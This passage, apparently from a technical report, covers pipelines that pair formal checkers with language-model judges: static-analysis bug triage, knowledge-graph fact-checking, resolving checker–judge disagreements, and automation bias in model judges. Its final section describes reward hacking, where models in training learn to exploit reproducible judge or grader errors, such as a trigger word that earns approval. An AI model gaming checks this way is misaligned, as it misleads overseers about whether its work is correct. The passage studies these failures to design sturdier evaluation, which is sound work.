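The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that EVIDENT loses fewer than about 7% of real bugs. For n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives 7.5% here. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because none of a few patients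 had a bad reaction. Li and colleagues would need to test EVIDENT on about 300 real bugs, and lose none, to bring the limit below 1%.

Even 7% may be too optimistic for other code. Suture reported 39 of the 40 bugs, all in two groups of drivers, and CodeQL, another analyser, reported only one. If the bugs resemble each other, they provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model. EVIDENT lost no bugs with any of the four models, but these results don't amount to 160 independent trials because all four models faced the same 40 bugs. Despite these limitations, EVIDENT still did better than the systems in which GPT-5.5 decided, since the best of those lost 11 of the same bugs.

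### When a team may prefer the model's decision

The usual argument for removing more false alarms is that people stop reading long lists. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that developers respond to false alarms by ignoring warnings, and a real bug on an unread list is as good as lost. But the lists that the systems left behind in the GPT-5.5 test were similar in quality:

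| | EVIDENT | BugLens | Codex, told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings left to review | 98 | 59 | 66 |
| Real bugs among them | 40 | 26 | 29 |
| Share that are real | 41% | 44% | 44% |

Suppose a team has time for only 59 reviews and recognises every real bug it looks at. It would find 26 bugs by reading all of BugLens's list, or about 24 by picking warnings at random from EVIDENT's. For that team, BugLens is slightly better and takes less effort to set up. A team with time for 98 reviews would find 40 bugs with EVIDENT and still only 26 with BugLens.

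At Tencent's rate of 10 to 20 minutes per warning, the 39 extra reviews would take between 6.5 and 13 hours and turn up 14 more bugs, or roughly half an hour to an hour per bug. An hour is worth spending to find a write outside an array in the clinic's program, but it may not be for a misaligned button, where the clinic could reasonably let the model decide.

How safely a model can dismiss warnings also depends on the kind of bug. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 review security warnings about small Java test programs. It wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. The rate was 1% for SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, and 85% for weak hashing, where a program scrambles data with an outdated method. The agent often dismissed hashing warnings because it regarded them as advice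 about good practice. On 50 recent warnings about C and C++ projects, the same agent dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and one of 28 real bugs. A team might trust the agent with SQL injection warnings and send hashing warnings to a person. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting it suppress warnings automatically in every category.

A team should measure these rates on its own code before it relies on them. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) scored models on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.91 on a standard benchmark but only 0.37 on warnings from real projects. GPT-5 scored highest on the real projects, at 0.955, but still missed about 9% of the real vulnerabilities.

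EVIDENT also doesn't cover many warnings. Li and colleagues tested it only on memory and integer errors, and only where the original tool could report the route from an untrusted input to the suspect line. Eva cannot determine whether a hashing method is too weak for its purpose. Either a model or a person has to judge such warnings, and a model may be acceptable if a second reviewer checks a sample of the warnings it dismisses.

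Where EVIDENT does apply, a team can use both methods without giving the model the power to dismiss warnings. Eva would remove the warnings it can rule out, and a model would then sort the rest, putting the most likely bugs at the top. If the model made a mistake, a real bug would move down the list, but a reviewer with enough time could still find it.

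## Fact-checking with curated databases, models and web search

Eva can rule out an error in a driver because the code determines what the driver can do. To check a claim about the world, such as where a company has its headquarters, a pipeline has to rely on records that other people keep. Those records can be wrong, outdated or incomplete, so a lookup gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

### What a knowledge graph records

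A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. One entry in DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, reads "Arya Stark → creator → George R. R. Martin". A program can look up an entry like this quickly and show people exactly what it found. Wikidata, the largest open graph, covers more than 120 million people, places and other things. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) links some of the graph's classification errors to its loose editorial policy, which lets any user edit it.

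Wikidata entries are added by people and bots rather than derived from axioms, so they can be wrong or out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited a sample of little-known Wikidata facts and found that about 75% of the headquarters entries were out of date. Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, for example, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. For sculptures, Wikidata often listed the foundry that cast the bronze as the "creator". Better-known entries are probably more accurate, because more people read and correct them.

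A missing entry shows that a claim is false only if the database is complete. The clinic enters every appointment in its calendar, so if the calendar shows none at 10:00, the slot is free. DBpedia doesn't contain every fact, so a claim can be true without appearing there. Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, call this an "open-world" setting and criticise earlier systems for assuming that the evidence must be in the knowledge graph.

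Even an entry that differs from the claim may not refute it. A person has only one birthplace, so "born in Hawaii" contradicts "born in Canada". But a film can belong to several genres, so an entry that lists it as science fiction does not rule out horror. A checker should treat a mismatch as a refutation only if the relation allows just one answer.

### A pipeline that searches the graph first

Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, built a fact-checker that turns to the web only when DBpedia has too little:

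1. Software picks out the people, places and things that the claim names and matches them to DBpedia.
2. It retrieves the entries that directly involve them, and a small ranking model keeps the five most relevant to the claim.
3. A language model reads the claim and these entries and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Either of the first two answers is final.
4. If the answer is "not enough information", a model writes three to five search queries. The program collects up to 100 snippets of web text and keeps the best five.
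5. A model reads the snippets and decides again.

The claim that George R. R. Martin created Arya Stark stopped at step 3 because an entry matched it. The claim "Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president" went on to a web search, where the program found an article that called Donald Trump the president-elect, and the model then answered "refuted".

A model makes the decision in step 3 as well, although this looks like a cascade with a formal checker at the front. The model can misread a correct entry, and the software can match a name to the wrong person before the model receives any input.

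### What an F1 score of 0.93 leaves out

Kolli and colleagues tested the pipeline on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia and labelled. The best version had an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this test, precision is roughly the share of the pipeline's verdicts that are right, and recall is roughly the share of claims that get the right verdict. The table shows results with GPT-4o mini, a slightly weaker model than the one that got the best score.

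| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's own knowledge) | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| Graph only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Graph, then web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |

Adding the graph to web search raised F1 by only 0.008, which could easily be chance on 1,000 claims. The graph's clearer benefits are that people can inspect the entry behind a verdict and that the pipeline needs fewer searches. One configuration of the pipeline searched the web for about 23% of claims.

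The figures also allow a rough estimate of where the mistakes arose. The graph stage gave a verdict on about 778 of the 1,000 claims (0.734/0.944, or 78%), getting 734 right and 44 wrong. The whole pipeline got about 916 right, so the web stage must have got about 182 of the other 222 right and 40 wrong. The graph stage was more accurate, at 94% against 82%, but made about half of the mistakes because it decided most of the claims. Web search could not correct the graph stage's mistakes, because a verdict at step 3 ends the process.

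The score also excludes claims with FEVER's third label, "not enough information". When Kolli and colleagues included those claims, accuracy was 70%. The instructions for the web stage allow the language model to answer only "supported" or "refuted", so it has to guess when the snippets don't settle the claim. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot properly report that evidence is missing.

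They defend the exclusion by arguing that a web search can find enough evidence to judge many of the claims labelled "not enough information". To test this, they took 150 such claims for which the pipeline had found evidence and asked two graduate students whether the evidence was sufficient. At least one student said yes for more than 70% of the claims, but the published agreement figures imply that both did so for only about half. The students also saw the pipeline's verdict, and the sample left out claims for which the pipeline had found nothing. The result shows that the web can hold sufficient evidence for a claim when Wikipedia doesn't, but it doesn't justify forcing a verdict on every claim.

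### Checking medical answers

Medicine has some of the largest curated databases. The Unified Medical Language System combines more than 200 vocabularies and records over 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this system to build FAITH, which scores AI models' medical answers.

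FAITH has GPT-4o split an answer into single claims, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". It then matches the terms to the database, allowing for synonyms and spelling variants, and finds the shortest chain of entries that connects them. A claim scores higher if the relations in the chain resemble the relation in the claim, because a drug can be linked to a disease either as a treatment or as something patients with that disease must not take. Chains through very general concepts count for less. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores, from −1 to 1.

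Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 questions. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with FAITH's scores, compared with 0.08 for a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer. FAITH's scores still account for only about half of the variation in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, and FAITH located these claims with an F1 of 0.62. That is good enough to show a reviewer where to look first, but too low for approving medical advice without a person reading it.

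Coverage is harder to judge. If FAITH cannot match a term, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average. This is more accurate than calling the claim false, but the main text doesn't report how many claims are left out. An answer with one matched, correct claim and nine unmatched ones could score well, so a pipeline that uses such a score should also show the share of claims the score is based on.

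### Marking where the stored facts end

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *ReGraM* that another medical graph, PrimeKG, had 68% coverage for questions about drugs and therapies and 60% for genes and proteins, but only 16% for diseases and symptoms, which patients are likely to ask about.

ReGraM answers medical questions and changes its method when the graph runs out. It splits a question into as many as three parts, retrieves up to 15 entries for each, and chooses one of three modes:

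| Entries found | What the model may use | How it presents the partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Only the entries | A short answer based on them |
| 1 to 9 | The entries, and further facts that it proposes and a second model accepts | Its reasoning, step by step |
| None | Its general knowledge | Opens with "Based on general knowledge," |

The opening phrase in the last mode is simple and useful because it lets readers see that no stored fact supports that part of the answer. But the phrase may be lost in the final step, when a model combines the parts into a "conclusive" answer, because the model's instructions do not tell it to keep the phrase. It would be safer for the program to add the phrase after the model has finished writing.

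The number of entries is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In one question about a patient with frequent urination and reduced bladder capacity, the entries and partial answers pointed to interstitial cystitis, but the model finally chose chronic cystitis. Lee and colleagues found that ReGraM raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 46% to 54% compared with an earlier system, but accuracy fell from 22% to 20% on a test where "none of the above" was correct. They suggest that a model confined to a small set of entries tends to pick the most plausible option among them.

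### Which stage causes the errors

The cystitis answer was wrong even though the system had found the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their fact-checker searches text passages rather than a knowledge graph, and a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, judges 293 claims from FEVER and two other datasets. They ran it first on small stores of selected evidence, where almost any search succeeds, and then on full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages.

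The table covers the errors on claims for which human annotators had identified evidence.

| What went wrong | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The program found it but did not pass it all to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
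| Total | 62 | 90 |

When evidence was easy to find, 56 of the 62 errors came after the search had succeeded. In the full collections, most errors occurred when evidence was missing or not retrieved. The two columns aren't quite comparable in the last row because, for one collection, the full test counted evidence as delivered if the judge received any passage from each cited web page, even an irrelevant one.

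Fixed rules applied after the judge's verdict caused some of the late errors. They check that the judge has cited suitable evidence, and change the verdict to "not enough information" if it has not. In the small-store test, the rules changed 24 verdicts, of which ten had been right before the change and only five were right after it. One rule gives extra scrutiny to claims about what somebody said, and it mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for a verb of speaking. In another case, the judge's reasoning correctly refuted a claim about Labor Day, but the judge entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the contradiction but could only change the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

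More searching did not improve accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches made about nine model calls per claim and was right on 54% of 714 further claims, while a single search, with about one call per claim, was right on 56%. A designer should therefore find out which stage is failing before adding more searches. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend saving the evidence, the judge's original verdict and the final verdict for this purpose.

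Among the Wikipedia claims, results changed most for those labelled "not enough information". The fact-checker got 49 of these 65 right with the small stores, but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. The full collection had pages on the same subjects, and the judge usually treated them as enough to rule a claim true or false. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether good evidence supported those verdicts, and the re-examination by Kolli and colleagues suggests that it may have for some. Still, a judge that mistakes related pages for proof will rule claims true or false when evidence is missing, and a larger database gives it more related pages to misread.

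### One claim, three states of the database

A pipeline like Kolli and colleagues' might look up the claim that Roku has its headquarters in San Jose, which has been true since the company moved there in 2019.

| The graph's entry for Roku's headquarters | Verdict from the graph | Does it search the web? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | Supported | No | Right |
| None | Not enough information | Yes | Right, if the search finds a current source |
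| Los Gatos | Refuted, or not enough information | Only in the second case | Wrong if the model refutes the claim |

An outdated entry is more dangerous than a missing one because it can prevent the search that a missing entry would trigger. Kolli and colleagues reduce this risk by instructing the model to refute a claim only if an entry clearly contradicts it. However, the pipeline still accepts the outdated claim that Roku is in Los Gatos, because it matches the old entry exactly.

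Dates would help with both claims. If the entry read "Los Gatos, until 2019", the program could exclude it when checking a claim about the present. The old entry should still be kept, since someone may need to check where Roku was in 2018. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle outdated facts, also advises against overwriting old statements where the history is itself the record. Updating the pipeline's copy of the database is worthwhile but not enough. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) compared facts from a 2015 copy of Wikidata with the current version and discarded any that had disappeared. That method would have missed Roku's old address while the current version still contained it.

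### When to question a match

As with software, the pipeline should record which entry settled a claim and keep "unknown" separate from "false". But a positive result is less conclusive here. Once a working proof kernel accepts a proof, no outside source can count against the theorem, and a company's written refund policy settles what the policy says. A knowledge graph only contains facts that other sources establish, so a recent filing from Roku is better evidence of its address than any Wikidata entry. A match should therefore be enough to accept a claim provisionally, until a later and more authoritative source overturns it. A model's unsupported disagreement should not overturn it, though it can be a good reason to search.

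Searching the web after every database match would lose most of the savings from using the database, so it makes sense to recheck only facts that can change, such as a pharmacy's address, and not fixed ones, such as a patient's date of birth. If a clinic's calendar program sends patients a pharmacy's address, it should look for a current source whenever nobody has confirmed the entry for several months.

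## Resolving disagreements between checker and judge

A checker and a model judge can disagree only when a pipeline sends the same case to both. Having both review the important cases provides a second opinion, but the designer then has to decide what a disagreement means, which depends mostly on what the checker found.

### A decision table

In this table, "proved" means the program meets its specification on every possible run, given the checker's assumptions. "Refuted" means the checker has produced a counterexample, a run that breaks the specification.

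| Checker | Judge | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Accepts | Accept the program | Nothing counts against it, although both may have missed the same gap |
| Proved | Rejects | Keep the proof, and review the specification | The judge may have noticed something that the specification leaves out |
| Refuted | Accepts | Replay the counterexample on the real system | If the system fails, the judge was wrong; if not, the checker's assumptions may be |
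| Refuted | Rejects | Reject the program, and send the counterexample to whoever will repair it | The counterexample shows what to fix |
| Unknown | Accepts | Accept, and label the verdict as the judge's | The checker has supplied no evidence |
| Unknown | Rejects | Reject, and label the verdict as the judge's | The checker has supplied no evidence |

Without the label, people will assume that a program which passed through a formal pipeline has a formal guarantee. Where a mistake could do a lot of harm, the clinic may prefer to treat every "unknown" as a refusal.

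If only one of a tool's verdicts is reliable, the other belongs in the "unknown" rows. For example, an answer matcher may reject a correct answer because of its format. Tao and colleagues found that one matcher rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because the model had put it in a box. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that sending only a matcher's rejections to a model, as StudyBench does, raised recall by about 3 points over the matcher alone and kept precision above 98%.

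A failed proof attempt is inconclusive, because the fault may lie in the specification or the prover, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out. A pipeline should therefore record "refuted" only when the tool produces a counterexample that someone can check.

### When the judge objects to a proof

A judge's objection cannot make a valid proof invalid, but it can be evidence that the proof is about the wrong thing. Suppose that 5% of specifications are flawed, and that the judge objects to 60% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proved programs, the numbers would be:

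| | Flawed specification | Sound specification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge objects | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Judge does not object | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after an objection:

P(flaw | objection) = (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.03 ÷ 0.125 = 24%

The judge's objection raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 24%, which justifies a review. Reviewers who read only the disputed specifications will find a flaw in about one in four, compared with one in 20 if they picked at random. But if the pipeline let the judge overrule the proof, it would throw out 95 sound results to stop 30 flawed ones. Some of those 30 programs might also be fine, as IronFleet's server was when its specification omitted a requirement that the code met anyway.

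The answer depends heavily on the 5% rate of flawed specifications. An audit in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, found that at least 14 of 100 statements did not match the intended problem. At that rate, the chance of a flaw after an objection from the same judge would be 49%. If half the specifications were flawed, as in the CLEVER benchmark, it would be 86%. The relevant rate, however, counts only specifications that some program has been proved to meet. Four of the 14 faulty statements were impossible to prove, so they would never reach this row of the table.

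Amster and colleagues measured how judges behave in this situation, since Dafny had accepted all 182 flawed contracts in their test. A judge that saw the requirement and the contract together flagged about 88% of the flawed contracts but also 20% of the faithful ones. If 5% of specifications were flawed, only 19% of its flags would be correct. Their two-step tool, which compares the requirement with a blind back-translation, flagged 94.5% of the flawed contracts and about 8% of the faithful ones. At the same 5% rate, 37% of its flags would be correct, mostly because it flags fewer faithful contracts.

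Those flaws were planted, and real ones may be harder to spot. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications for programming-contest problems. It objected to 142 of the 191 flawed ones, or 74%.

A review should check both whether the specification allows wrong results and whether it excludes valid inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. For a lowercase letter, the specification allowed any capital as the result, so turning "a" into "Q" would have passed. It also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted this specification and also accepted an empty one.

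The quickest way to settle an objection is to turn it into a concrete case. Agarwal and colleagues made specifications executable, so that a program could test whether they accept a given input and output. One of their examples is a search for the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from 0, the right answer is 1. If a judge objects that the specification allows any position containing 20, a program can test whether the specification accepts 3. If it does, the objection is right, and nobody has to evaluate the judge's argument.

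### When the judge disputes a counterexample

A checker can report a counterexample that is valid in its model of a system but can't occur in the real system. In *ESBMC-Arduino*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) checked 123 real programs for small industrial controllers, looking for overflow, where the result of a calculation is too large for the 16-bit numbers that many of these controllers use. The checker reported possible overflows in 54 programs, but none was genuine. Some depended on a sensor reading of −32,764, although a typical sensor input on these boards produces only values from 0 to 1,023. When they limited each input to what the hardware can produce, all 54 false alarms disappeared.

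A judge that dismissed those alarms because "sensor readings are small" would have been right, but the same reasoning could lead it to dismiss a real bug. If a program multiplies a reading by 100, a reading of 328 gives 32,800, which is above the 16-bit maximum of 32,767. The result wraps round to −32,736, and an alarm meant to sound when a tank is nearly full might stay silent. An engineer can reproduce this overflow by feeding a reading of 328 into the board, but no sensor signal will produce −32,764.

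If the system fails in the replay, the checker's refutation stands, whatever the judge thought. For bugs that depend on timing, the replay has to force the same order of events, because an ordinary run may succeed by luck. If the input cannot occur, the engineer should correct the checker's assumptions so that the same false alarm does not return. An input counts as impossible only if something enforces the limit that rules it out, as a sensor's hardware enforces its range. No such limit stopped a user's program from sending a negative count to the Android sound driver.

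Sometimes the system does what the counterexample predicts and the behaviour is acceptable, as back-to-back appointments might be at the clinic. In that case, the specification is too strict.

### How a checker's result can bias a judge

The decision table is useful only if the judge's verdict is independent of the checker's. People tend to rely too much on automated results and discount evidence against them, a tendency called automation bias. Liu and Gao tested whether models show the same bias toward a static analyser's output.

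They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair had one version with a known vulnerability and one in which developers had fixed it. A model had to decide whether each function was vulnerable, sometimes with the help of notes about its risky operations. The notes came in six forms:

- no notes at all;
- every true note the analyser produced;
- only true notes about the operations that the fix affected;
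- only true notes about other operations;
- false assurances, which claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check;
- false alarms, which claimed that a fixed function lacked a check.

One false assurance cited a check on line 12, but that line only returned an error value. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from whether the notes were true, not from their presence. The study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits, though most models saw only some of the six forms.

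True notes barely helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, which could be chance. The effect of false notes depended on their direction, as the first four configurations show:

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
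| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances significantly reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and sometimes raised it. Models tend to look for a check when told it is missing, and in a fixed function they find it, but they tend not to look when told it exists.

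The models' answers fit this explanation. DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. It could recognise most false assurances but usually didn't check them unless asked. Qwen Plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and the false assurances did not mislead it in this test.

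Liu and Gao noticed the asymmetry in the first four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction before testing the other seven. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards the note's claim, compared with true notes. On average, assurances moved verdicts 16 points further than alarms did, with a 95% interval of 10 to 24 points, and the difference was positive for six of the seven models.

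Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify and raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Liu and Gao had picked the best of four methods using the same data on which they first measured its benefit, which tends to exaggerate that benefit.

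Checking the notes separately worked better. One call compared each claim with the code, and a second call audited the function with the refuted claims marked. In a test on 300 unseen pairs, with the method fixed in advance, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate when the notes gave false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, but this increase was not statistically significant. In an earlier comparison, showing the refuted claims helped more than silently removing them.

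The notes came from an analyser that Liu and Gao built themselves, and the models saw short functions in isolation. Anyone could refute the false assurances by reading the function, so mistakes by real tools may be harder to catch.

A judge can still be misled when it is able to investigate for itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed its task. Adding a single false note attributed to a "domain expert" overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the agent because the note said it had failed. When the two Claude judges erred, they had usually reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

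In this study, false reports of failure did more harm than false reports of success on four of the five datasets, the opposite of Liu and Gao's result. The exception was a dataset of software repairs, where the judges could see passing tests. The results may differ from Liu and Gao's because their alarms pointed to an operation that the model could check, whereas the expert's note here was a general verdict with nothing specific to refute. A designer shouldn't assume that bias runs in only one direction.

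For one judge, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts that a note overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected from 30% to 12%.

It is safest for the judge to give its verdict before it sees the checker's, and for the pipeline to keep that first verdict. Suppose seeing the word "proved" halved the share of flawed specifications the judge objects to, from 60% to 30%. In the earlier example, the judge would then miss 35 of the 50 flawed specifications instead of 20. If the judge needs the checker's findings as evidence, a separate call should verify them first.

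### Why checker and judge should not vote

Voting makes sense when the voters answer the same question, are about equally reliable and make different mistakes. A checker and a judge answer different questions, because the checker tests whether a program meets its specification and the judge considers what people meant. If one checker and one judge disagree, a vote ties. Adding two more judges to break the tie would let three models outvote a proof. They could also approve a program even though a replay had shown it double-booking a doctor.

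Judges also share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

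This affects how much weight to give a unanimous objection. In the Bayes example, each objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 6 (60% ÷ 10%), so three independent objections would raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to 92%. With Kohli's correlation, three judges count as about 1.7 independent votes, and the chance rises only to roughly 52%. That is a good reason to review the specification first, but it doesn't justify overruling the proof.

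Letting the judge overrule the checker is no better. In the variant of EVIDENT that allowed this, GPT-5.5 dismissed four real bugs that the analyser had kept.

### When a person should decide

People should decide what the requirement means. They don't need to decide whether a proof is valid or a replay failed, because a machine can check both more reliably. Suppose the judge rejects the clinic's proved booking program because the program can book a doctor who is on leave. A machine can confirm that the specification allows this, but only the clinic can say whether it should, since some doctors may see urgent patients during their leave.

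A person should also settle the disagreement when nobody can turn a serious objection into a test, or when replaying a counterexample would be unsafe. Until that person decides, the pipeline can hold back the new version if a mistake would have serious consequences.

Reviewers have automation bias too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence that people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and follow its advice when it is wrong. The clinic's manager should therefore decide whether the disputed booking is acceptable before seeing a "verified" badge or the judge's verdict. Checking the booking takes less time than reading a formula, and the other verdicts are less likely to influence the manager's answer.

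### What to record

The pipeline already keeps a record of the checker's verdict. For each disagreement, it should add the requirement, the judge's original verdict, the concrete case and the final decision to that record. It should also save whatever is needed to run the check again. EVIDENT, for example, keeps the harness, the result of each validation check and the analyser's output, so that Li and colleagues can repeat a dismissal without relying on the model's explanation.

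The record should also give the cause. *Formal Conjectures* sorts faulty statements into three groups, which work equally well for other specifications:

| Cause | Example from the clinic | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: the English was clear, but the formula was wrong | The formula compares appointments on different days | The formula |
| Underspecified: the English left out a detail | The rule doesn't mention appointments that meet at 10:00 | The English and the formula |
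| Source: the English was not what its author intended | The policy forbids all bookings during leave, but the clinic wants to allow emergencies | The policy, then the formula |

The project has corrected 291 faulty statements, and at least 83% of the errors were in translation. The maintainers found many of them by regularly running automated provers on the whole collection and inspecting surprising results. When a system proves or disproves an open conjecture, a person checks that the formal statement matches the original problem before anyone counts the conjecture as solved. Attempts to formalise one question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that the published question itself needed extra conditions.

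The clinic should also record disagreements caused by a wrong assumption in the checker, such as an impossible sensor reading, or by a mistake by the judge, even though the specification is sound in these cases. With these included, it can gradually replace the invented 10% in the Bayes example with its own rate of false objections. To estimate the 5% and the 60%, it also has to review some proofs that the judge accepted, because flaws that the judge missed don't show up as disagreements.

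Each confirmed flaw should become a permanent test. If the clinic decides that doctors on leave must not receive routine bookings, the disputed booking becomes a case that every later specification has to reject. The clinic then has to prove the program again, because the old proof covers only the old rule.

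## Whether gaming moves to the cases the judge decides

The calculations so far treat a judge's mistakes as accidents, which can be too optimistic if the submitter gains from them. Suppose the clinic pays an outside supplier for each change to the calendar program that its pipeline accepts, or trains an AI model to write the changes and rewards it for each acceptance. Either way, work that exploits the judge's weaknesses earns as much as good work and may be easier to produce.

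### The argument and its conditions

A checker whose "accepted" verdict is reliable will not accept a bad change, however well it is disguised, but a model judge can. A supplier who wants to cut corners will therefore do best on the cases the judge decides. A model in training can also learn to cut corners on those cases, even without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever was approved, and the only bad outputs approved are those the judge missed.

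The argument depends on four conditions:

1. The submitter can influence which cases go to the judge. A supplier might, for instance, write code so convoluted that the verifier times out. If the checker can only certify good work, this condition holds automatically, because every bad program ends in "unknown" and goes to the judge.
2. The judge makes mistakes that the submitter can find and reproduce.
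3. The submitter can try many times and learn the results.
4. The judge's approval earns as much as the checker's. StudyBench avoids this by leaving the judge out of training, and HERO limits it by giving the matcher's verdict priority.

If one of these conditions fails, the judge will still make more mistakes than a sound checker, but its error rate should stay close to the rate measured in testing.

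### What repeated attempts do to a small error rate

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad changes. If a supplier submits 100 bad changes and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

The supplier has a better than even chance of getting a bad change accepted within 35 attempts. To keep that chance to 5% over 100 attempts, the clinic would need a judge that accepted no more than about one bad change in 2,000.

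The 87% could be too high or too low, because a judge's mistakes are rarely independent. If the judge always errs on the same 2% of changes and never on the rest, a supplier who submits one bad change 100 times has only a 2% chance of success. But if the mistakes come from some feature that the supplier can add to any change, one success is enough to learn which feature works, and almost every later attempt will succeed. The judge's average error rate could be 2% in both cases.

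*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by the automatic graders that developers use in training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how common it is than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. In one study, a rule-based checker's mistakes on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, those eight attempts are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones, although the difficulty of the problem may explain part of the correlation.

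In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and predictable checker errors. They trained models to do decimal sums, adding errors to a perfect checker. Random errors mostly slowed training. When the checker approved any answer that contained a certain word, accuracy could collapse, even if few answers contained the word at first. Gupta and Joshi report that, for one word, the model ended up with 0.6% of its sums right, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When a word earned approval only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

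Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker that makes more errors can do less harm. A checker that accepted near misses on one side of the right answer could make accuracy collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made strictly more errors, only kept accuracy from rising past a certain level.

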